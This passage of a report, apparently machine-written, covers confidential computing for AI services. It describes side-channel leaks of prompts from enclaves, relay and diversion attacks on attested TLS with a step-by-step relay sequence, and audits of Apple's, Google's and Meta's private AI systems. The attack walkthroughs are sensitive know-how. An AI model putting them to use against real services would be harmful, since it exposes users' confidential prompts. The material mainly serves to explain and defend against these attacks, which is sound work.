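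On AMD's servers, *Relocate-Vote* (2025) exploits the zeros that fill much of a program's memory. SEV-SNP lets the host move a CVM's pages, and each page's ciphertext depends on its address. If the host moves many pages through one address, the most common ciphertext there probably stands for zero, and the host can map where the nonzero data is. According to Jo and colleagues, this revealed partial information about a prompt. The attack must read ciphertext, so Ciphertext Hiding should block it.

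### Traffic and shared caches

Some leaks were found on ordinary systems, and their effect on a TEE can only be inferred. The clearest case is network traffic. Chatbots usually send an answer in pieces as the model generates it, and encryption hides the words but not the size and timing of each piece.

*Spill The Beans* (2025) summarises two studies that inferred information about a language model's output from its encrypted traffic. One used response times to estimate how many tokens the model had produced, which could reveal the target language of a translation or the category a classifier had chosen. The other used the lengths of successive tokens to reconstruct whole sentences, with a second language model guessing words that fit. Neither method requires seeing inside the server, and a TEE protects data only until it leaves in encrypted form, so both should also work against a confidential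 service that sends its answers in the same way. The host can see this traffic, as can anyone else on the network route.

*I Know What You Said* (2025) describes a program that recovered a language model's prompts and answers through the cache of a processor they shared. The recovered answers were 94.8% similar to the originals, and the recovered prompts were 82.7% similar. The program ran on an ordinary computer, but Hornetz and colleagues have since shown that a host can observe the cache use of a TDX machine precisely enough to read prompts. The same leak would probably affect models inside enclaves.

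A serving program can also keep its own cache. If two customers' requests begin with the same words, the program may reuse its earlier calculations and answer the second request faster. *LLM Prefix Cache Reconstruction*, an entry in the security company Promptfoo's database, explains that one customer can use this difference in speed to discover what another has sent. Encrypting the program's memory would not prevent this leak, because it comes from the program's own behaviour.

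| What the observer watches | Where researchers measured it | What it revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer lookups | Inside TDX | Prompts, on average 91.5 to 94.2% similar |
| Weights the model skips | Inside TDX | Prompts and answers, BLEU above 0.95 |
| Where memory holds zeros | SEV-SNP | Partial information about a prompt |
| Shared processor cache | Ordinary computer | Answers 94.8% and prompts 82.7% similar |
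| Size and timing of replies | Ordinary connections | Sentences, languages and categories |
| Reused calculations | Ordinary shared services | Text that another customer has sent |

Such leaks matter more when the model acts as an agent, which carries out tasks on someone's behalf and may hold their passwords and the history of earlier sessions. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) lists side-channel leaks during text generation among six open problems for running agents in TEEs.

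### Defences and what they cost

The most thorough remedy for leaks through memory access patterns is constant-pattern execution, in which a program accesses the same memory whatever its input. Hornetz and colleagues built a tokenizer this way and describe the slowdown as acceptable. A service that skips inactive neurons would have to compute all of them instead, losing a speedup of up to two times.

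Jo and colleagues suggest an option with less overhead: storing the weights in a random order in an encrypted file, so that the host doesn't know which page belongs to which neuron. However, the order stays the same between requests, so a host that can send its own prompts could relearn this mapping. Oblivious RAM techniques would prevent this by repeatedly reshuffling the data, but with more overhead.

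Because HyperTheft depends on repeated values, Yuan and colleagues propose adding a tiny random amount to each intermediate result before the network writes it to memory. Networks tolerate small errors, so the enclave would not have to remove this noise afterwards, whereas in partial shielding it does. The researchers expect the effect on accuracy to be small but have not measured it.

Traffic needs different defenses. Padding adds meaningless bytes so that every message has the same size, and batching sends several tokens together so that an observer cannot measure each one. Padding uses more bandwidth, and batching delays the text. A model that writes 50 tokens a second and sends them in groups of 25 would show new text every half second. An observer could still estimate the answer's total length from the number of messages, unless the service also pads the answer to one of a few standard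 lengths. To protect reused calculations, a service can give each customer a separate cache, but it then cannot save time when different customers' requests begin the same way.

Nearly all of these defences are software inside the CVM, so a provider can adopt them without waiting for a chipmaker or the host. Attestation also measures this software, so if the provider publishes its code, a customer can check that the protected tokenizer is handling their prompt.

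## Attested TLS: connections diverted to the wrong machine

A CVM that leaks nothing still doesn't protect a client whose connection ends on a different machine. In 2026, researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, a German university, used formal models of the protocols to prove that the usual ways of connecting to an enclave allow this. They took no data from real systems and have not published attack code.

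### Two proofs in one handshake

TLS (Transport Layer Security) encrypts ordinary secure web connections. A certificate authority, a company that browsers trust, signs a certificate that links a server's name to its public key. The client can use the certificate to verify whose server it has reached, but not what software the server is running.

Sardar (2025), in *Identity Crisis in Attested TLS for Confidential Computing*, sets attestation beside this. It tells the client which software holds a public key, but not whose machine that software runs on or where the machine stands. Attested TLS tries to provide both proofs over one connection. In simplified form, the ordinary handshake that opens a connection has five steps:

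1. **ClientHello.** The client sends a random number and its half of a key exchange.
2. **ServerHello.** The server sends its half. Both sides can now compute a shared secret that an eavesdropper cannot. They encrypt everything from here on, although the client doesn't yet know who is at the other end.
3. **Certificate.** The server sends its public key and certificate.
4. **CertificateVerify.** The server signs the conversation so far with its private key, which proves that it holds the key.
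5. **Finished.** Each side confirms that it saw the same messages, and they switch to new keys for application data such as a prompt.

A CVM can supply its attestation report before, during or after these steps. If it prepares the report beforehand, the client cannot tell how old the report is. Most of the products Sardar's group examined use intra-handshake attestation, in which the client sends a nonce in its ClientHello and the CVM puts a fresh report into the Certificate message.

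In many of these designs, the attestation report replaces the ordinary certificate. Cocos AI, a system for joint computation on confidential data, switches off the standard certificate check and runs its own, as its developers Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina explain in *TLS and TEEs*. By default the CVM signs its own certificate, so no third party has vouched for the server's name.

### Diversion: the right software on the wrong machine

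The missing name makes it easier for an outsider with a stolen attestation key to divert customers to a fake server. *RATS Security Considerations* (2026), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, defines a diversion attack as redirecting a connection meant for one provider to a compromised machine. The attacker needs control of the network and the attestation key of any one machine in the world.

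Suppose the law firm's client program looks up the address of its AI service, and the attacker substitutes the address of a rogue server. The client sends its ClientHello to that server, and the genuine server never receives it. The rogue server answers with a forged report, as in the TEE.fail example. The client has no name to compare, so it accepts the connection.

An attacker without a stolen key can still divert the connection to another uncompromised machine running the same software. The contract then stays inside a TEE, but the machine could be in a different data centre, according to slides from the software conference FOSDEM (2026). A firm that must keep its clients' documents in one country would not notice if the contract went to another.

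Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026) write in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* that one compromised TEE anywhere could undermine every attested TLS connection. This applies to clients that accept any genuine processor.

### Relay: a genuine report from somebody else's connection

In a relay attack, the rogue server sits between the client and the genuine server. The host can easily arrange this because it carries the CVM's traffic. The example below follows the design used by Cocos AI, in which the attestation report covers the nonce and the CVM's public key. It assumes the attacker has obtained the matching private key but no attestation key.

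1. The client sends a ClientHello with its nonce. The rogue server intercepts it.
2. The rogue server opens its own connection to the genuine server and passes on the nonce.
3. The genuine CVM creates a key pair, obtains a report covering the nonce and the public key, and sends the report in its Certificate message.
4. The rogue server answers the client with its own half of the key exchange, so the client now shares a secret with the rogue server. It then forwards the genuine certificate and report.
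5. The rogue server uses the stolen private key to sign its conversation with the client.
6. The client checks the chipmaker's signature, the measurement, the nonce, the public key and the signature on the conversation. All are correct.
7. The client encrypts the contract and sends it. The rogue server decrypts it.

The report accurately describes the genuine machine, but the client has encrypted its data for another one. The attack is easier if the report contains only the nonce, because the rogue server can then present its own key instead of having to steal one.

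### Seven ways of binding the report

Sardar and two colleagues used ProVerif, a program that checks security protocols mathematically, to study the problem. The user describes the protocol's messages and an attacker who can read, block, change and insert them but cannot break sound encryption. The program then looks for any sequence of messages that violates a stated goal.

The goal was that if a client accepts a report on a connection with key *x*, and a CVM produced that report on a connection with key *y*, then *x* and *y* must be the same. In the relay above they differ, because the client and the genuine server are on separate connections.

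The researchers tested seven values that a CVM could place in the report field it fills in itself. The products below appear in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, 2026) and in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, a September 2026 draft by a larger group that includes Sardar and Dubeyko.

| Value in the report | Where the researchers found it |
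|---|---|
| The random number in every ClientHello | Meta's Private Processing, as of July |
| A separate attestation nonce | No product named |
| Early exporter, a value computed from the ClientHello | No product named |
| The server's public key | No product named |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | No product named |
| Attestation nonce and server's public key | Contrast, Cocos AI, an industry prototype, Meta's updated specification |
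| Attestation nonce, public key and early exporter | An earlier draft standard |

None of the seven prevented relay attacks, because they all lack a secret that only the two ends of the particular connection share. An attacker can pass a nonce along. The early exporter depends only on what the client sent, so it does not identify the server that answered. The public key helps only while the private key stays secret.

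The group distinguished three levels of binding, according to which key the report is bound to: the shared secret, the key for the rest of the handshake, or the key for application data. Binding to the application key is the strongest level, and that key protects the prompt. According to Miladinovic and colleagues, none of the seven values achieved even the weakest level. They propose a change to the CertificateVerify message that would achieve the middle level. The strongest may be impossible during the handshake, because the application key depends on messages up to the server's Finished, which the server sends after the report.

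The model covers handshakes in which only the server proves its identity, and leaves out those that start from a key agreed in advance. Neither limit does much to exempt the products in the table from the findings, because the researchers know of no attested TLS design that uses such keys. ProVerif shows what follows if somebody steals a private key, but it cannot estimate how hard the theft would be.

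### What the attacker must have

All four variants require control of the network path between client and server. They differ in the secret that the attacker must also hold:

| Attack | Secret needed |
|---|---|
| Diversion to an honest machine elsewhere | None |
| Diversion to a rogue machine | Attestation key of any one machine |
| Relay, report covers only a nonce | None |
| Relay, report covers the server's public key | TLS private key of the CVM that the attacker impersonates |

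Stealing the TLS key is the hardest part of the relay attack on Cocos AI. The attacker must extract the key from a CVM quickly, because Cocos AI makes a new key for every connection. This is still feasible, since TEE.fail and BreakFAST both provide ways to extract secrets from a CVM.

But an attacker who can read all of a CVM's memory could read the contract there. A relay attack therefore matters most when the TLS key leaks but the rest of the memory does not. This could happen if the operator creates the key outside the CVM and supplies it later, or if the CVM generates a predictable key. The September draft mentions a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors, which could return poor random numbers while reporting success. The draft does not show that any attested TLS product created a weak key as a result.

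### Cocos AI, Contrast and Meta

CVE-2026-33697, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, concerns only Cocos AI. NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail* lists versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as affected, on both SEV-SNP and TDX. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) blurs this by mentioning the number in a sentence about Meta and Contrast, neither of which appears in the entry.

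The researchers reported the flaw to the developers of Cocos AI in October 2025. When the entry appeared in March 2026, it offered no patch, only advice such as keeping firmware current. Miladinovic and colleagues accepted the finding and planned to adopt the change to CertificateVerify, then look into attestation after the handshake. They argued that an attacker must first break the CVM's memory isolation. That is true of this flaw, but in August Cocos AI disclosed two more, each rated 9.1 out of 10 for severity. One let a client on SEV-SNP accept an attestation report whose binding field was empty. Such a report isn't linked to the connection, so an attacker would presumably not need the TLS key.

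Contrast, from Edgeless Systems, runs groups of programs in CVMs. It accepted a valid report from any machine, as long as the report showed the right software and firmware. According to OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026), an attacker must intercept the network traffic and have forged reports or secrets from a single TEE machine in their possession. The flaw, CVE-2026-100835, has a score of 7.4, and the entry lists versions before 1.16.0 as affected.

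Meta's Private Processing runs AI features on WhatsApp messages inside CVMs. According to *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, the system's attestation reports contained no timestamp or random number from the client before the firm's review, so a client could not tell a new report from an old one. The version that Sardar and colleagues described in July 2026 included the client's random number but not the server's key. If their description is correct, a relay attack on that version would not have required a stolen key.

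Meta's updated specification covers both an attestation nonce and the server's key. The September draft still describes Meta's system as vulnerable, but the attacker now has to steal a TLS key, which is an improvement. The full audit report, Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2026), treats theft of that key as a physical threat. The auditors did not find the relay attack, and according to Miladinovic and colleagues, they had not used formal methods.

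Privasys, another vendor, published a series of advisories in early September. The next day, it moved two of its software libraries to attestation after the handshake. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-108268* (2026) lists a critical flaw in how a related product, enclave-os-virtual, checks the origin of data. The versions recommended in October fix the flaw.

The September draft overstates the evidence against intra-handshake attestation when it counts 14 published entries. Three of them describe the same Cocos AI flaw, and the most severe concerns the substitution of software images in Contrast. The draft also calls attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing and compares the 7.5 score of CVE-2026-33697 with the lower scores of BadRAM and Fabricked. That comparison is questionable because an attacker may need an attack like BadRAM or Fabricked to steal the TLS key.

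### Attestation after the handshake

Sardar favours an approach that does not change the ordinary handshake. The server identifies itself with a normal certificate. Once the connection is established, the client sends a fresh request over it, and the CVM returns a report that covers both the request and a secret value derived from the connection.

A rogue server between the client and the genuine CVM has a separate connection to each, with different secrets. The CVM's report matches its connection to the rogue server, so the client computes a different value and rejects the report. This check works even if the attacker has stolen the TLS private key. The client can also repeat the check later, which suits an AI agent that stays connected for hours. However, the connection can carry data before the client has checked the software, so a client program that sends its prompt too early loses the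 protection.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has a working group called SEAT (Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport) to standardise attested TLS. An early draft of the group's charter requires fresh evidence for each connection and forbids changes to existing TLS messages. The second rule would exclude the researchers' repair to CertificateVerify. But the responsible IETF director said at a November 2025 meeting that nothing was excluded yet, according to the *SEAT* minutes.

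In July 2026, one intra-handshake draft was withdrawn by its authors, and the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, archived a prototype based on the same idea. A successor draft keeps the report in the handshake and adds another check afterwards. Sardar and colleagues ask what the early report then contributes. They have a stake in the answer because Sardar co-wrote the competing proposal, but other IETF participants have reproduced their results. Sardar says in the abstract of a talk on the identity crisis that that proposal is still undergoing formal analysis.

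Services may not have to wait for a standard. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) presents TLSLatch, which ties attestation to the current connection and checks the server's identity separately. TLSLatch requires no changes to applications, TLS libraries or certificates. Its developers tested it on CVMs from the Chinese chipmaker Hygon.

### Does adding a name repair the flaw?

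Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* objects to headlines that called the core of confidential computing broken. Anjuna sells confidential computing software, but it is right on its main point that the researchers broke a way of building the protocol, not the hardware or attestation itself. Sardar had already proposed in 2025 using attestation to supplement the server's certificate rather than replace it.

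This fix prevents diversion attacks by an outsider. A rogue server with a stolen attestation key can forge any attestation report, but it lacks the private key for the AI company's certificate. The fix does not prevent relay attacks, which the group still found in a model where it had already fixed diversion.

Checking the server's name also does little to protect users from the operator, whom confidential computing is supposed to keep out. Whoever controls a service's domain can get a certificate for any machine. For a WhatsApp user, a certificate would confirm that the server belongs to Meta, the company that should be unable to read the messages. Protection against the operator has to come from tying the attestation report to the connection's shared secret.

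Even that fails if the operator holds a stolen attestation key, because the operator can forge a report with the correct secret and also present a proper certificate. No handshake design can detect this, so the client can only limit which machines it accepts. Sakurai proposes that a trustworthy organisation vouch for its own machines, which would counter both diversion and relay as long as nobody can physically attack those machines.

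IETF participants have asked how a client would learn which processor identifiers are legitimate. Sardar notes that customers in a public cloud have to trust the provider about a machine's identity and location. A list of approved machines therefore offers little to a customer who distrusts the provider.

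## Private AI services: what Apple, Google, Meta and others build around the enclave

Apple, Google and Meta each run an AI service that is supposed to hide users' requests from the company. Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles tasks too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac, and Google's Private AI Compute does the same for Pixel phones. Meta's Private Processing summarises WhatsApp messages and suggests wording for replies. It also runs WhatsApp's Incognito Chat, according to PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box*.

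A user who distrusts one of these companies needs more than attestation, because the company writes the software inside the enclave and usually controls the data center. Apple, Google and Meta have therefore added protections that limit what an attacker gains by breaking into one server.

### Hardware and attestation

Apple's original servers, introduced in 2024, use neither TDX nor SEV-SNP. They contain Apple's own chips and run a cut-down version of its phone and computer operating systems. In the design that Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes, the whole server runs only software that Apple has signed, and there is no remote shell for administrators to log in with. (Apple's "Secure Enclave" is a separate security processor that guards the server's keys. It does not run the model.)

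In June 2026, Apple announced that it would also send some of its most demanding tasks to Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan, a security chip that checks a server's start-up software. Apple says it doesn't rely on confidential computing alone there. It also requires the host's firmware and operating system to be attested and open to inspection. Apple and Google developed open-source host software for this purpose, as Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) explain in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*. The service was still a preview in July, according to InfoQ (2026), and Apple was adding the protections gradually.

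Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a system in which the servers that receive and route requests run as CVMs on AMD's SEV-SNP. The model runs on Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, which are not in a conventional TEE. Google says its hardened TPU servers, on which nobody can open a shell, offer comparable protection.

The phone relies on Google to check AMD's attestation report. It encrypts its request so that it can be decrypted with a key that Google keeps in a central store. The store uses the key for a server only if the server has a token from Borg Prime, the system that manages jobs in Google's data centres. Borg Prime issues the token after checking the attestation report. This account comes from *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), an audit that Google commissioned from the security firm NCC Group.

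Meta also uses SEV-SNP, with NVIDIA's H100 GPUs. According to Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026), the WhatsApp app checks the attestation report itself. The app contains AMD's root key and a list of minimum firmware versions.

| | Apple's own servers | Apple on Google Cloud | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Apple chips | TDX, NVIDIA Blackwell, Titan | SEV-SNP, TPUs, Titan | SEV-SNP, NVIDIA H100 |
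| Owner of the machines | Apple | Google | Google | Meta |
| What the user's device checks | All the server's code, against a public log | Software that Apple has approved | A key that Google gives only to approved servers | Chip, firmware, software and model, against a log at Cloudflare |
| Who can inspect the software | Anyone | Anyone, Apple promises | Auditors whom Google admits | Researchers whom Meta accepts |
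| Attackers the maker says it resists | Its own staff and skilled physical attackers | The same, including in the supply chain | Insiders, alone or together | Its own staff and a malicious host |

### Hiding who is asking

An attacker who has broken into one server would like to send a particular person's requests there. The three services try to prevent this by choosing the server before anyone at the company knows whose request it is. In outline, they do it like this:

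1. The device shows that it belongs to a legitimate user and gets a signed token.
2. It sends its first message, with the token, through a relay run by another company. The relay sees the device's internet address but can't read the message.
3. The service sees the relay's address instead of the user's. It checks the token and picks one or more servers.
4. The device checks that those servers are genuine and encrypts the prompt for them.

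The company could connect the token with the device if it recognised the token from step 1 when it came back in step 3. Apple and Google prevent this with RSA blind signatures, which let the company sign a token without seeing it. In an invented example, the company's public numbers are 33 and 3, its secret number is 7, and every result is the remainder after division by 33. The device's token is 5. It picks a random number, 2, and disguises the token as 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves 7. The company signs this disguised token by raising it to the power of the secret number, and 7⁷ leaves 28. The device divides 28 by 2 and gets 14, which is a valid signature on the token because 14³ leaves 5. The company has seen only 7 and 28, so it can't connect the token 5 or the signature 14 with this device.

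Encryption keys can also identify a user. If the company gave one person a unique key, every request made with it would identify that person. Trail of Bits reported two problems of this kind in Meta's system and rated both medium severity. Meta now distributes the keys through Fastly, an outside company that also runs Meta's relay, so that Meta can't give one user a unique key.

Google's relays belong to Cloudflare and Fastly. Anderson and colleagues point out that Google and a relay company could together match requests to users, most plausibly under a court order. Google might also be able to do this alone by comparing sign-in times with request times. If only one person signs in during a given minute and one request arrives just afterwards, that person probably sent it. The auditors rated this as a medium risk, and Google replied that its large number of users makes such matching difficult.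 A relay can't hide the user's identity if the prompt itself reveals it, as a law firm's contract probably would.

According to Meta's white paper, the app bypasses the relay for some features and contacts the chosen server directly after selection, so Meta may see the user's address. In these cases, Meta relies on random selection from a minimum number of servers and a strict limit on retries. Without the retry limit, Meta could keep refusing a victim's connection until random selection sent the victim to a compromised server.

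### Public logs of the software

Dishonest software also gets a valid measurement, so Apple keeps a public log of its releases that it can add to but can't secretly alter. The user's device sends data only to servers whose measurements appear in the log. Apple could still release software that spies on users, but doing so would leave public evidence.

Apple also publishes the programs themselves, but they may appear up to 90 days after the log entry. A bad release could therefore run for some time before outsiders could examine it. To help outsiders test the software, Apple supplies a simulated server that runs on a Mac. Apple has also released source code for some of the components and pays between $50,000 and $1 million for reports of serious flaws, according to SecurityWeek.

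Cloudflare keeps Meta's log. According to the white paper, the log is a simple list rather than a Merkle tree, which would let outsiders check that nobody has changed or removed an entry, so users depend more on Cloudflare's honesty. Entries for the basic system image expire after some weeks and those for models after some months, and Meta publishes a list of withdrawn releases every three hours. These measures stop an attacker from going back to an old release with a known flaw.

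Meta gives researchers its programs but keeps its model weights and system prompts (the standing instructions to the model) private. The log still includes fingerprints of these private files. Meta says the files contain no code, and it stores the weights in a format that can't run code when the server loads it. A private file therefore shouldn't be able to send messages elsewhere by itself, but outsiders can't check what the model has learned or what Meta has told it to do.

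In November 2025, Google published fingerprints of its programs but not the programs themselves. Anderson and colleagues found that verifying the system required access to Google's internal tools, so only Google and auditors it admitted could do it. Google planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence in later releases.

### Servers that keep nothing

All three companies say their servers discard a request after answering it, so an attacker who breaks in should not find earlier prompts. Apple's servers encrypt their storage with a random key that they replace at every restart and never save. Logs can leave the machine only if they are of a type that Apple has defined and reviewed in advance.

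Meta's servers store nothing between messages, so WhatsApp resends the earlier conversation with every new message. The model server also doesn't reuse calculations from one request in the next, which should prevent the timing leak between customers that such reuse causes.

Crashes are harder to handle, because engineers normally study a copy of the failed program's memory. Google has turned these copies off, and showed this to the NCC Group auditors over a shared screen by crashing three programs. The auditors noticed that developers could still read the programs' error messages, and asked Google to show that these never contain user data. Google replied that it automatically removes everything except fixed text written by its programmers. The auditors had to take Google's word for part of this, since they couldn't use its internal systems.

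### Inspecting hardware before it goes into service

Apple takes high-resolution images of a server's components at the factory, then seals the server and activates a tamper switch. Staff check the machine again when it reaches the data centre, in front of an outside observer. Apple issues the server a certificate only after these checks, and iPhones won't send data to a server without one.

The accounting firm EY (2026) examined this process for the year to 30 April 2026 and concluded that Apple's controls were effective. Each certificate-signing session needs people from three Apple teams and may cover thousands of servers, each of which must pass five checks. EY didn't assess physical security at Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC, the companies that house some of the servers, although a dishonest technician would be most likely to get at a server there. The period it examined also ended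 before Apple announced its expansion to Google Cloud. EY addressed its opinion to Apple, certain security researchers and business customers, so it isn't meant for ordinary iPhone owners to rely on.

For the servers at Google, Apple keeps a ledger of every piece of hardware in the service, and outsiders can check the ledger for changes. This should expose any added or swapped machine. Apple does not mention imaging or tamper switches for these servers in its announcement.

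### What the auditors found

Trail of Bits spent 12 weeks auditing Meta's system in 2025 and reported 28 problems, eight of them high-severity. According to its account of the audit, several arose because the CVM accepted data from the host without measuring it.

One problem was that the system loaded configuration files after taking its measurement. A Meta insider could have added a setting that made the CVM run malicious code at start-up without changing the attestation. Meta now rejects dangerous settings. Another problem was in the tables the host uses to describe the machine's hardware to the CVM. A malicious host could have invented a device with access to the CVM's memory. Meta changed the start-up software to check these tables.

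The app also trusted the firmware version stated in the attestation report. An attacker who had broken old firmware could make it report a newer version, and the machine would have passed the app's check for outdated machines. The app now reads the version from AMD's signed certificate, which the old firmware can't change.

The first two of these attacks would not have required breaking AMD's hardware. Trail of Bits expects other companies to make similar mistakes. Before launch, Meta fixed 16 of the 28 problems and partly fixed four. It chose not to fix the other eight, all of low or informational severity, and explained why.

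NCC Group also audited Meta's service, spending 115 person-days on it according to CyberInsider's *WhatsApp's AI system passes security audit but with asterisks*. NCC Group judged the system's privacy protection strong but warned about critical dependencies. heise online's *Writing Help* reports 21 findings from this audit. Trail of Bits' findings bring the total to 49, though some may overlap. The audit included retesting Meta's fixes, according to NCC Group (2025).

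NCC Group spent 100 person-days auditing Google's system and reported 11 findings: three medium, four low and four informational. One medium finding was the timing problem. The other two, which Google was already working to fix, were ways to crash a program by filling its memory. The result looks much better than Meta's, but the audit left out the AMD-based platform that runs Google's CVMs. Trail of Bits found some of its most serious problems in the equivalent part of Meta's system.

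Anderson and colleagues conclude that the design protects users well against dishonest employees but not against Google as a company, which could make Borg Prime approve a server that copies users' data. They regard this as unavoidable because Google makes the chips that process the prompts. A chipmaker can indeed always build in a backdoor, but changing a chip is far harder than issuing a false token. Google could make false tokens detectable by letting phones check attestation against published software, as Apple and Meta do.

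### One technician, one server

Suppose a technician at each company has a few minutes alone with a server and fits an interposer to its memory. The attacks shown so far would also require the technician to control the host's software, perhaps with a colleague's help.

On Apple's own servers, the technician first has to get past the seal and the tamper switch. None of the interposer attacks described earlier was tested on Apple's chips, but Apple assumes that a skilled attacker could succeed and read the data the server is processing.

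At Google Cloud, Apple's service depends on TDX, which DDRop and TEE.fail both defeated in the laboratory. Both attacks required changes to the host's software, which Titan is meant to detect. Apple also requires attestation from at least two independent vendors for any component that could leak user data, so a forged TDX report alone should not be enough. On paper, this is the best defense against DDRop among these designs. Apple has promised the technical details in an updated security guide.

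Google's own service checks the host's software with Titan too, so the technician faces a similar obstacle. If they got past it, they could read prompts on an AMD server that receives or routes requests. Google says it has hardened its TPU servers against physical theft of data, but it has published too little for outsiders to judge that claim. It also relies on guards and locks at its data centres.

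Meta looks the most exposed to this attacker. After Trail of Bits raised the risk of physical attacks, Meta began to publish a list of the processors it has authorised. The app would reject a key stolen from a machine whose processor is not on the list, but the technician's server is on it. Meta also watches its hosts for signs of tampering, including new expansion cards, but an interposer in a memory slot is not an expansion card. The attestation that Meta describes covers the CVM and AMD's firmware but not the host's operating system, so a colleague with control of the host could change that operating system without the app detecting it.

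In all four cases the technician gets whatever arrives at that server and can't choose the victims. But a patient attacker could still learn something about most regular users. If a service had 1,000 servers and sent each request to one at random, someone who made ten requests a day would have about a 97% chance of reaching the compromised server at least once in a year. A single request to Meta can reveal a lot because it includes the earlier conversation. Meta also considers region when it assigns servers, so an attacker could improve the odds by picking a server near the victim. Trail of Bits noted this possibility but rated its severity as only informational.

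### Protecting the weights as well

Relays and random selection don't protect a model's weights. Every server that runs the model needs them, so a technician who gets only a random sample of prompts from one machine could take the entire model from it (or from a few machines, if the model is too large for one). Keeping no user data doesn't help either, because the weights stay in memory as long as the service runs.

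Google and Meta have less need to hide model weights from a cloud operator, because they run their own models on their own machines. Apple's position changed when it moved some of its models to Google's data centres. TDX and NVIDIA's GPU protection may now keep Apple's weights from Google, but Apple's five published requirements for the service cover users' data and don't mention weights.

Smaller AI companies usually rent their machines. Google Cloud offers them CVMs with a confidential NVIDIA GPU, which it advertises for protecting sensitive models and private prompts. One customer, Vertebrae, processes records of workplace discussions and says it needs signed proof that both the main processor and the GPU are in a TEE. The TEEs should keep Google from reading the records, but Vertebrae's own staff may still be able to, depending on the software the company runs in the CVM.

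The company's own administrators can be a weak point even when the CVM is sound. Many companies manage their servers with Kubernetes, and Schambach and colleagues point out that a Kubernetes administrator can open a command line inside a CVM with an ordinary management command. Their design, EnclaveX, gives the data's keys only to the attested AI program, so an administrator who enters the CVM still can't decrypt the data. It also stops administrators from copying the program's memory. Schambach and colleagues say that EnclaveX withstands physical attacks such as probing the memory, but it is built on TDX, and TEE.fail and DDRop have shown that TDX doesn't provide that protection.

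*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, a research system for AI agents that protects a model's weights from both the cloud operator and the agents that use the model. It runs on SEV-SNP and H100 GPUs. A separate CVM for each agent would take about 18 seconds to start, and a server can hold only about 500 CVMs, so Omega puts many agents into one. Of the privilege levels that AMD's hardware offers inside a CVM, Omega uses the highest for a small monitoring program, the next for the software that manages the agents, and the lowest for the agents and the model server. The managing software passes the weights to the model server, and the agents can't reach them.

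Omega's attestation covers the agent's program, the model and any small added weights, so customers can check which model handles their data even if its owner keeps the weights secret. Omega is designed to protect against a cloud operator who controls all the software outside the CVM. It does not defend against physical or side-channel attacks, so the owner of a valuable model would still have to trust anyone with physical access to the server.

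## Who is responsible for what: chipmakers, cloud operators and customers

Privacy in a confidential cloud depends on three parties. The chipmaker designs and repairs the hardware, the cloud operator guards and updates the machines, and the customer checks the result before handing over secrets. The customer can be two parties, an AI company that rents the CVM and that company's users, such as the law firm, who send it their data. In its documents, each party leaves some risks to the others, and a customer who has read only the marketing material may not know which.

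### What Intel and AMD leave to others

TEE.fail uses an interposer to read encrypted memory and steal keys. AMD responded that "physical vector attacks are out of scope for AMD SEV-SNP". It pointed to the same threat model in response to Battering RAM, which feeds the processor data from the wrong memory location. Intel wrote that TEE.fail "does not change Intel's previous out of scope statement".

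Intel also does not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, for WireTap or Battering RAM. Many companies use that catalogue to decide which machines need attention, so their tools won't flag the problem. Customers have no repaired TCB version to ask for either. Intel expects anyone who relies on an attestation to understand how well the machine is physically protected. It says owners can show which machines they control by identifying the platform certificates they hold. In practice, customers have to find out who operates the machine and depend on that operator to secure the building.

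Intel is less careful about these limits in its marketing. In its security report, Intel (2026) promises "end-to-end protection for sensitive AI workloads" through confidential computing and TDX Connect, which protects transfers between a CVM and a device such as a GPU. A customer could reasonably assume that "end-to-end" includes the wires between the processor and its memory.

Intel's *Breaking the Root of Trust* makes a stronger claim. It sets side channels aside, looks at attempts to break guarantees such as confidential computing isolation, and concludes that "no such issues have been discovered externally on Intel's latest platforms". But TEE.fail extracted an attestation key from a fully updated fifth-generation Xeon, and Intel's own announcement lists Xeon 6 among the affected processors. The likely explanation is that Intel doesn't count attacks it considers out of scope. In its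 2026 report, Intel also notes that AMD reported 77% more vulnerabilities in its confidential computing firmware from 2023 to 2025. That figure is weak evidence about which design is safer, because outsiders can study AMD's firmware more easily.

Chipmakers sometimes fix problems they have ruled out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes how an attacker with physical access could run code on the Secure Processor. AMD began releasing firmware against this attack in December 2025 as an extra layer of defence. It may have handled TEE.fail differently mostly for a practical reason, since firmware cannot change the memory encryption engine.

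Severity scores are another poor guide for customers. AMD scored Fabricked, an attack in which the host misroutes the Secure Processor's writes, at 5.9 out of 10. The scoring system lowers a flaw's score if the attacker needs administrator privileges. That makes sense on an ordinary server, but not in confidential computing, which is meant to keep the host's administrator out. AMD also scored the flaw as causing no loss of confidentiality, although the attack let the host read a CVM's memory. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* list the same flaw as a risk to both confidentiality and integrity.

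Something similar seems to have happened with Staleus, an attack that makes the Secure Processor read old data. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access*, which appears to cover this attack, says practical exploitation depends on precise timing, but the researchers reported success every time. A customer is better off asking what an attack achieved and whether the attacker they fear could carry it out.

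### What cloud operators take on

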